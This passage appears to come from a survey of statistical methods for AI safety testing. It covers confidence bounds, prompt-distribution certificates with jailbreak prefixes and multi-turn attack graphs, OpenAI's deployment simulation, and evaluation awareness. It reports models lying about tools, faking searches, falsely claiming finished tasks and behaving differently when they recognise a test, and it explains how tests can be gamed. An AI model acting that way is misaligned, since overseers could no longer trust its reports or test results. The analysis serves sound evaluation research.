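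The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of categories, which leaves 0.25% for each of 20 categories. Since 0.25% is 5% squared, its logarithm is twice as large, and the bound for a category with no observed failures rises from about $3/n$ to about $6/n$. With 50 prompts, the exact bound is 11.3%. The tester needs the correction to claim that every category is below its bound, or to pick out a category after seeing the results, but not to make a claim about one category chosen in advance.

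Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, criticises Bonferroni as a default for comparing models on the same items, where the results are strongly dependent and less conservative corrections work. That objection matters little here, because if the categories have separate, independent prompts, the exact correction gives $5.97/n$, compared with $5.99/n$ under Bonferroni.

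*HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), fits a multilevel Bayesian model in which responses are grouped by prompt, prompts by subdomain and subdomains by domain. The model pulls each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, most strongly where data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues say this makes a separate correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary and gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points.

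This is a sensible way to estimate performance across similar tasks, but it can be dangerous for rare harms. If 19 categories contain insults and the twentieth contains requests for help with explosives, clean results on insults will lower the estimated failure rate for explosives. That is justified only if the categories resemble each other. The paper also treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. If all failure rates are assumed equally likely before testing, a model with ten clean answers has an interval from 0% to 24%, and one with 1,000 has an interval from 0% to 0.3%. These models are equivalent under the paper's rule, although the first might fail on a tenth of prompts.

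Small categories also make the choice of interval more important. Arawjo ran simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items and warns against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. When a category has no failures, the bootstrap gives a zero-width interval, as the normal approximation does, because resampling 50 passes always gives 50 passes. Bowyer and colleagues found that normal-approximation intervals were too narrow in small clustered tests, even with clustered standard errors. They recommend a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model, which puts a prior on the correlation instead of requiring a single value.

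### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester who can keep adding prompts gives the model several chances to pass. Suppose the tester starts with 299 prompts and keeps extending the test to allow for the failures so far, up to four failures in 913 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 1% will then pass about 12% of the time, instead of 5%. With no limit on the number of prompts, the model would be certain to pass eventually, though it might take an extremely long time.

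A tester who does not fix the number of prompts in advance can use a sequential test, a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After $n$ prompts and $k$ failures, the tester calculates how much better a failure rate of 0.1% explains the results than a rate of 1%:

$$R = \left(\frac{0.001}{0.01}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{n-k}$$

If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance that $R$ ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the tester checks. The tester can therefore stop as soon as $R$ reaches 20 and conclude that the rate is below 1%. Being able to check after every response raises the number of prompts needed only slightly, from 299 to 332 if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 255 more.

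### Prompts the developer has already used

All of these calculations assume that the model does not depend on the test prompts. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a failure rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 300 prompts. Each version has a 4.9% chance of producing no failures. If the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version produces no failures, and the developer can release that version and report an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. Testing the chosen version on 300 new prompts would give a valid bound.

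If the developer changes the model after each test, what a pass shows depends on what the tester reveals. Suppose the tester keeps the prompts secret and says only whether the model passed all of them, and the developer revises the model after each fail and stops at the first pass. Before the tenth attempt, the developer has learned only that nine versions failed, so the prompts can influence the revisions only through those results. The tester can treat the ten versions like ten categories and apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the number of clean prompts needed to show a rate below 1% from 299 to 528. But if the tester hands over the failed prompts, the developer can fix those and nothing else. In the extreme case, a model with a filter that blocks exactly those 528 prompts would pass every time, however it responds to others.

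*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) addresses a more general version of this problem. An analyst explores one dataset directly and can query a second, hidden one only through an algorithm. For each question, it compares the answers from the two datasets. If they roughly agree, it returns the answer from the first, which reveals very little about the hidden data. If they disagree, it returns the hidden answer with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. The analyst can ask very many questions, each chosen in light of earlier answers, as long as few of them draw on the budget. In a simulation with random labels, where no classifier could beat 50%, ordinary reuse of the hidden data produced apparent accuracies above 60%, and the algorithm prevented this.

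The method is hard to apply to small safety tests because its noise has to hide the influence of any single prompt. In a set of 300, one prompt changes the measured failure rate by a third of a percentage point, so the noise would easily be larger than a failure rate of 1%. The method also requires the test prompts to stay secret, and most benchmarks are public.

Public prompts can enter a model's training data, intentionally or not, which is called contamination. NAAIMES warns that familiarity with a benchmark's format, not just its contents, can raise scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests. The most accurate overall got 91.0% right on public prompts but only 33.8% on 145 new ones. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but the new prompts were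 probably also harder, because many disguised harmful requests as research or business tasks.

A random split would separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty. A benchmark's developers could write 1,000 prompts, publish 500 chosen at random and keep the rest private. The two halves would then differ in difficulty only by chance, so if a later model did much better on the published half, exposure would probably explain the difference.

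A tester who sends private prompts to a developer's servers discloses them to that developer. *NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, runs models on unseen data in a closed environment to reduce this risk. Its first three tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet offer a private set of safety prompts for chatbots.

### What the official guidance leaves out

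In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results. NAAIMES builds on that draft and recommends using diverse test items, to reduce the influence of quirks that many items share, and running a power analysis to check that there are enough items. But its guidance excludes red-team tests, refusal tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results, so it offers little help in deciding what to conclude from a clean result on harmful prompts.

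Software now handles some of the calculations. *evalci (2026)* implements clustered standard errors and corrections for multiple comparisons, and Arawjo's package chooses an interval to suit the data. These tools still require information on which prompts share a template and how many responses each prompt received. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the information about dependence needed to calculate a valid bound.

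## Guarantees over prompt distributions written down in advance

The three pharmacists who wrote 300 tricky dosing questions could have defined a population for their test by writing a procedure for generating questions instead of a list. Suppose they name 400 medicines, 10 kinds of patient and 25 ways to word a question, and a program makes each prompt by picking one of each at random. This specification defines a distribution over 100,000 questions. If the tester draws 300 prompts from it, samples one response to each and sees no failures, the upper bound of just under 1% applies to the failure rate over that whole distribution, including the questions nobody has tried, which are nearly all of them.

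Many of the 300 prompts will share a wording, but the tester doesn't need to correct for clustering, because the program picks the medicine, patient and wording independently for each prompt. The program uses only 25 wordings, so the bound doesn't cover prompts worded any other way.

The bound also applies to the average failure rate over the distribution, not to the failure rate on each prompt. A chatbot that always recommends an overdose of one particular medicine has a failure rate of 0.25% under this specification, and it passes the 300-prompt test 47% of the time. Nazeri and colleagues give a different guarantee, which bounds the elicitation probability of one fixed prompt.

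### Certificates for bias

Chaudhary and colleagues built the first certificates of this kind for bias. Their method, LLMCert-B, tests whether a model treats people differently when only the demographic group in the prompt changes. It has four steps:

1. The tester takes a set of prompts that are identical except for the group they name, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman.
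2. A program draws a random prefix and puts it in front of every prompt in the set.
3. The model responds to each prompt, and a bias detector compares the responses and returns one verdict for the whole set.
4. The tester repeats this with new prefixes, 50 in the main experiments, and calculates a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

Each draw is therefore a set of prompts with a shared prefix, and the failure rate is measured per set. A failure is whatever the detector flags, and the detector used for the profession sentences agreed with human annotators on 76% of pairs.

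The paper uses three distributions of prefixes. Random prefixes are strings of 100 tokens from the model's vocabulary, nearly all of them gibberish. Jailbreak mixtures start from a well-known, human-written jailbreak. A program inserts each instruction from another jailbreak between the sentences with 20% probability, then replaces each token with a random one with 1% probability. Soft prefixes add a little random noise to the jailbreak's embedding, the numbers that represent the text inside the model. This requires access to the model's internals, so soft prefixes were tested only on open models. The resulting prefixes do not correspond to any text a user could type.

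The base prompts came from two existing datasets: 250 sentences about professions from BOLD and 48 stereotypes about Black and white people from DecodingTrust. Each sentence or stereotype got its own certificate for each model and prefix distribution. The table shows some of the results for BOLD, converted from rates of unbiased responses to failure rates. The last two columns give the lower and upper bounds, each averaged over 250 certificates.

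| Model | Failures with no prefix | Failures with the unmodified jailbreak | Bounds, random prefixes | Bounds, jailbreak mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 59.0% | 0–8% | 58–78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5% | 49.8% | 0–8% | 33–56% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.8% | 25.9% | 0–8% | 17–40% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0–8% | 4–20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0–7% | 0–8% |

These models are long out of date, but the row for GPT-4 shows why a distribution can be more informative than a fixed list. The original jailbreak almost never produced a biased pair of responses, but random variations of it did so much more often. A benchmark containing only the original would have given GPT-4 a nearly perfect score.

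The results for random prefixes are about as good as 50 draws allow, since 50 passes out of 50 give an interval from 0% to 7.1% for the rate of biased responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ prefixes of this length, so about $7 \times 10^{498}$ of them could produce bias every time and still be consistent with 50 passes.

The averaged bounds in the table are not 95% intervals. Each of the 250 certificates behind them has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so about a dozen might miss it. But the ranges are far wider than they need to be for estimating the average failure rate over the 250 sentences. Each range is based on 12,500 draws, which is enough to estimate that average to within one percentage point.

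### Conversations as paths through a graph

A specification can also generate whole conversations. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents C3LLM, a framework that does this for multi-turn attempts to get dangerous information out of a model. The paper uses 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Of these, 28 involve chemical or biological weapons and similar dangers, and 40 involve cybercrime. For each goal, three language models wrote a total of 100 questions that approach it indirectly, for example by asking about a related person or book.

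A program builds a graph of the questions by linking any two whose similarity score is between 0.4 and 0.8, which makes them related but not near-duplicates. A conversation consists of five different questions, and it counts as a failure if the grader, GPT-4o, labels any of the five responses as revealing the harmful goal.

Four procedures choose the questions:

- Random node ignores the links and puts a jailbreak in front of each question with a probability of 20%.
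- Graph path follows the links, so that consecutive questions are related.
- Graph path with a harmful target also follows the links, but the last question has to be close to the harmful goal.
- Adaptive with rejection tends to move closer to the goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses. It gives questions in the preferred direction 2.5 times the weight of the others.

Responses within a conversation depend on each other, and the questions do too in the adaptive procedure. The Clopper-Pearson interval is still valid because each conversation counts as one draw and starts from scratch. Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations for each goal and procedure. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds for the cybercrime goals.

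| Model | Random node with jailbreaks | Graph path | Graph path, harmful target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |

DeepSeek-R1 failed most often when the procedure inserted jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b resisted those but failed more often when questions were related to each other. A tester who used only the random-node procedure would have thought Claude Sonnet 4 much safer than the other procedures suggest.

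Wang and colleagues also compared the certificates with fixed tests on the same questions. For DeepSeek-R1 and cybercrime, there were 160 specifications, covering 40 goals and four procedures. In 157 of them, the certified lower bound was more than five percentage points above the failure rate for single questions. This comparison favours the certificates, because a conversation gives the model five chances to fail. When the fixed test also used sequences of five questions, the lower bound exceeded the test's failure rate by that margin in only 22 specifications. Most of the extra failures therefore seem to come from asking several questions in one conversation, and fewer from drawing the questions at random.

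### A language for specifications, and what 50 draws can establish

Both projects wrote their own software to generate prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common programming language for doing this. A Lumos program declares a graph whose nodes are the parts of a prompt, such as a medicine, a disease or a question. It then samples some of the nodes, puts their text into a template, sends the prompt to the model and passes the response to a grader. The programmer sets a weight for each node, and the first line of the sampling code specifies the number of draws, the confidence level and the method for calculating the interval.

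The language also has rules to keep the draws independent. Every run starts from the same state, and outside tools, including the grader, must not retain anything from earlier runs or change between them. The same must be true of the model. If a company updates its chatbot halfway through a test, the draws before and after the update come from two different systems.

In a privacy example, the prompts asked a model to complete an email address from the Enron emails, a public collection of a bankrupt company's correspondence, after a random mixture of instructions that encourage disclosure. There were ten base prompts with 50 random prefixes each. Lumos called Beaver, a program that calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model keeps the address private, accounting for all possible responses instead of sampling one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the final bounds averaged 39% and 90%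 over the ten base prompts. For one base prompt, they were 4% and 95%.

Part of that width comes from Beaver's limits, which can be far apart for a single prompt. The rest comes from sampling. Because the observations are probabilities and not passes or fails, Lumos uses the empirical Bernstein method, which widens the interval on each side by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

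where $V$ is the variance of the observations and $\delta$ is the permitted error on that side, here 2.5%. Even if all 50 observations are identical and $V$ is zero, the second term is 20.9 percentage points. So at least 42 of the 91 points between 4% and 95% come from the sampling margins, and at most 49 from the gap between Beaver's limits. With 500 draws, the second term would fall to 2.0 points.

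Clopper-Pearson does better with pass-or-fail results, but 50 draws are still few. If 25 of them fail, the interval runs from 36% to 64%. Fifty draws are enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 fails in most cybercrime conversations of a certain kind. They can't show that any model fails less than 1% of the time, which takes 299 draws without a failure even with a one-sided bound. The papers on LLMCert-B and C3LLM justify using 50 draws by saying that the bounds change little with more, but at a failure rate of one half, going from 50 draws to 200 cuts the width of the interval from 29 points to 14. A certificate in LLMCert-B took only a minute or two to generate, so several hundred draws would have been practical.

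The main privacy result in *Lumos* is that Qwen3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing an email address under adversarial prompts. This figure averages lower bounds of 79% for three of the ten base prompts and zero for the other seven. The same three prompts produce the same 24% without a jailbreak, so the adversarial prefixes do not explain the result.

### How the weights change the answer

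Lumos can also generate images. In one test, a simulator drew street scenes in which the road was clear, and the program asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, whether a right turn was possible. Qwen2-VL correctly said yes in 83.2% of scenes in clear weather and in 6.0% of scenes in heavy rain. The 95% intervals for its accuracy were 78% to 88% and 3% to 10%. (The paper gives the sample size as 200 scenes, but 83.2% isn't a possible score out of 200. It would fit 208 out of 250.)

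Clear weather and rain were separate specifications. Suppose a tester merges them into one program that first picks the weather, with probability $w$ of rain. The failure rate is then

$$F = 16.8\%\,(1-w) + 94.0\%\,w$$

and the tester can get bounds on it by averaging the two published intervals with the same weights. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing, so the combined bounds hold with at least 90% confidence.

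| Weight on rain | Estimated failure rate | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.6% | 13–23% |
| 10% | 24.5% | 20–30% |
| 50% | 55.4% | 51–60% |
| 90% | 86.3% | 82–90% |

The model, the question and the grader are the same in every row, and all four certificates are valid. A developer can therefore lower the reported failure rate by changing the prompt weights, without changing the model. If nine-tenths of the draws come from prompts that the model handles perfectly, the overall failure rate is one-tenth of the rate on the remaining draws. The tester should fix the weights before seeing any results and report separate rates for the main parts of the specification, so that readers who prefer other weights can apply their own.

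For one goal in C3LLM, Wang and colleagues varied only the probability that the program inserts a jailbreak before a question. As this probability increased, the bounds for DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 generally rose, though Llama's fell slightly when nearly every question had a jailbreak. The bounds for Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b stayed low and roughly flat. The gap between the safer and less safe models therefore depends partly on this probability, which was 20% in the main experiments.

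Weights also affect what a certified rate means. Wang and colleagues write that a lower bound of 40% means at least 40% of possible question sequences can lead to a catastrophic response. This is correct if every sequence is equally likely, as in their example, but not for graph paths, which visit questions with many links more often than others.

### The dispute over artificial distributions

Real users' prompts don't follow these distributions. People don't start their messages with 100 random tokens, and they can't type a soft prefix. Wang and colleagues call the jumps between unrelated questions in the random-node procedure "unrealistic". Even a certificate with a very tight interval may therefore measure something that no user or developer needs to know. Kaur's warning about carrying a clean result over to another distribution applies here too.

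Artificial prompts can also distort what they are meant to measure. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues consistently found that templates that state a person's group explicitly make models appear to classify text associated with white people as negative at disproportionately high rates. LLMCert-B also uses prompts that name the group, so the same distortion could affect its results, though the paper does not study certificates. Drawing more prefixes would only make the estimate of the distorted rate more precise.

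A specification does at least make the claim explicit. Anyone can read the program, disagree with its weights and run it again with different ones, but nobody can rerun the process by which three pharmacists thought of 300 questions. A tester can also draw new prompts for every version of a model, which avoids reusing a test set. New draws protect only the random parts of the prompts, since the base sentences and jailbreaks are public and a developer can train on them.

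Chaudhary and colleagues add that certificates let people compare models and choose one with an acceptable risk. The comparison is fair only for the specification used, and the ranking can change under another. On the DecodingTrust stereotypes, the average bounds on the failure rate with random prefixes were 0% to 9% for Mistral-7B and 8% to 29% for Vicuna-13B, another open model. With jailbreak mixtures, Vicuna-13B did better, at 0% to 8%, while Mistral-7B had 1% to 15%. Some specifications also give different models different prompts. The adaptive procedure in C3LLM reacts to refusals, so models that refuse at different rates get different mixes of questions. It is still useful to compare how the models hold up against the same attacker, but the certificates then don't compare their responses to the same conversations.

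The reply works well for stress tests, which examine how a model behaves under a stated kind of pressure. It is much weaker if someone presents the certificate as evidence of how often users will see failures. For that purpose, LLMCert-B's guide for practitioners suggests that developers write specifications around prompts common in their own applications. The pharmacy could follow this advice by sampling its 400 medicines in proportion to sales, but the prompts would still use the pharmacists' 25 wordings rather than the customers' own.

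## Test prompts drawn from real conversations

Real users can write prompts very different from any a tester would write. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On a similarity measure that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, prompts from the same benchmark scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. On a second measure, based on a neural network's numerical summary of each sentence, the scores were 0.19 and 0.055.

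Part of this gap was inevitable, because prompts on one subject resemble each other more than they resemble a mixture of everything people ask. The gap also doesn't measure how much the failure rates differ. More interestingly, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so good scores on both, even together, don't show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is also limited, as Kaur acknowledges, because it covers ordinary use, while a deployed model also gets requests for harmful help and deliberate attacks, some of them encoded or disguised as role-play. AdvBench's prompts could be unlike ordinary questions but similar to real attacks, as its designers intended. Outsiders can't easily check this without a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

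A developer with a log can sample test prompts from it, as the pharmacy did in its first test. But the pharmacy was testing the model that was already answering its customers. A developer who wants to test a new model before release has only conversations with the old one.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay the old conversations with the new model. This method, which OpenAI developed and calls deployment simulation, has five steps:

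1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the graders' instructions, count each kind of misbehaviour, and record the rates as forecasts.
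5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, for instance, OpenAI took conversations with GPT-5.2 and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. One response per conversation can't show how users would react to the new model, for example by rephrasing a request it refuses. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

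The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

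The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The final forecasts therefore came after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day.

### Forecasts compared with what happened

OpenAI already had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues tested whether these prompts or the simulation better predicted if a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54%).

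Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, but the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Here a clean result on a curated set gave no warning of a change in use. However, the comparison depends heavily on this one category. Without it, the difficult prompts are right in 7 cases out of 10, and the prompts drawn from real conversations are right in 9.

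The threshold of 1.5 also matters, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Without the threshold, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 16.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 in each category gives 0.87. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both methods.

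Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple assumption. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the count they later observed. On average across the 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse than the old rates, which did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

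| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and a developer who relied on it would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, when it tripled.

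In defence of the method, Williams and colleagues note that the simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Selecting categories with large changes favours the simulation, because the old rate's error is the size of the change. Still, the simulation can sometimes predict a change, as it did for lying about tools, while the old rate never can. The simulation also seems more reliable for the direction of a change than for exact rates. Direction forecasts compare two simulated rates, so a bias that affects both models equally cancels out.

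Sampling error can't explain the misses. Each forecast seems to be based on about 200,000 responses, judging by the published figures. If so, the 95% upper confidence bound for harassment would have been about 44 per 100,000, well below the real rate of 63.4. The real rate exceeds the bound in about eight of the 20 categories, but sampling error alone should cause this in only about one. A Clopper-Pearson bound on the simulated rate is valid for the simulation, but to apply to real use it needs an allowance for all the other differences between the two.

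### Changed prompts and unfaithful replays

Two things can differ. Users may send the new model different prompts, or the replay may not reproduce the conditions of real use, such as a working search tool. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after the release by having GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prompts from GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it answers prompts from its own, and $r(5.4)$ for the rate in real use. Then

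$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the forecast error. On the right, the ratio of the two replays reflects only the change in prompts, because both replays use the same model and software. The ratio of the replay to real use reflects only the difference in conditions, because both use the same model and draw prompts from the same source.

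The largest errors came mostly from the replay conditions. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software and what real users get, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a software difference is easier to fix than a change in what people ask.

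But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart. The paper warns that its results don't show how well the method would work for a model with substantially new abilities or tools, which could attract prompts missing from the old log. Prompts also change while a model is in use. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the developer's standing instructions may explain some of this. More recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts. A tester who knows how the mix of prompts has changed can also reweight the results, but reweighting adds assumptions.

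Replaying is hardest for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. An agent may edit files or send messages, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated run of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

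OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a newer use of the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Chance would rarely produce such a gap if the tasks were independent, though tasks from the same employee or project may well be related. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

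### What the log leaves out

The 1.3 million conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise business customers, the coding product Codex and the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. These exclusions probably skew the sample, because someone planning a crime may prefer a Temporary Chat, and someone running thousands of automated attacks would probably use the API. The forecasts and the real rates both leave out this traffic, so even a perfect match between them would provide no information about it.

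According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages daily. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is one of several approaches to estimating rare failures.

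There has been little opportunity to test the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI knew of only one significant new kind in ChatGPT during the period studied, the calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. A rerun of the audit on a simulation of that release showed that it would have found the hacking beforehand. But one success with a fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how often the audit misses rarer or subtler ones.

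### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can't see ChatGPT's logs, but they could replay WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the anonymised text.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A regulator could hardly base a decision about a single category on that accuracy.

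Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. They call the predictions "surprisingly accurate", and 95% of them were within 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 11, of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is therefore compatible with a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The correlation on the logarithmic scale was 0.65. The agreement is still notable because the conversations were two to three years old and about two thirds had at most two user messages.

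Predictions from WildChat were much worse in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors there were on average about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses must account for much of that average, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. WildChat contains few agent conversations, so replaying more of it would not help. The comparison used real rates from ChatGPT, where agents do less than in a coding product, so errors for coding agents could be larger.

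Outsiders also cannot see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which can show whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat in a way that requires no private company data. They replayed 10,000 of its conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge produced almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out that bias.

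The old model's real rates of misbehaviour may offer a simpler way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary chats. They predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as the private simulation did, and the private simulation predicted them better than WildChat did. If developers published these rates for each model, outsiders would have a good starting forecast without replaying any conversations.

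### When a model recognises a test

All the calculations so far assume that the model treats a prompt in a test the same way as it would in use. That may be false if the model can tell when someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts that it takes to be real and on 0.1% of those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share $q$ of the prompts as tests, its failure rate is

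$$F = 0.1\%\,q + 1\%\,(1-q)$$

The failure rate is 0.11% when $q$ is 99% and 0.95%, almost nine times as high, when $q$ is 5.4%. A confidence bound computed from the recognisable prompts would be correct only for the model's behaviour when it classifies a prompt as a test.

These values of $q$ are close to real measurements. Williams and colleagues showed complete exchanges to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a corresponding figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations. The tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

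A model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested while answering. Depending on the type of alignment test, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in one only 1.2% to 26.8% of the time. The wording of the question also affects whether a model identifies a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave average probabilities of at most 0.05 that two sets of transcripts were tests when asked about the transcripts' motivation, and above 0.89 when asked about their origin.

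A model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. Each had a signal that separated WildChat prompts from benchmark prompts better than chance, though the models showed no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of their responses. The signal barely predicted which responses mentioned a test. It may partly reflect differences in style between chats and benchmarks, so it is not clear evidence of a hidden belief about being tested.

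The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation and was designed to test the model's behaviour greatly reduced the influence of the model's own values on its answers, for almost all models tested. Such information can change behaviour, but the second part of the note could have worked as a hint to be careful, and a model that notices a test unaided may react differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of awareness in open models were only weakly related, with just one of 15 correlations statistically significant. A high detection rate is therefore not enough to show that behaviour changed.

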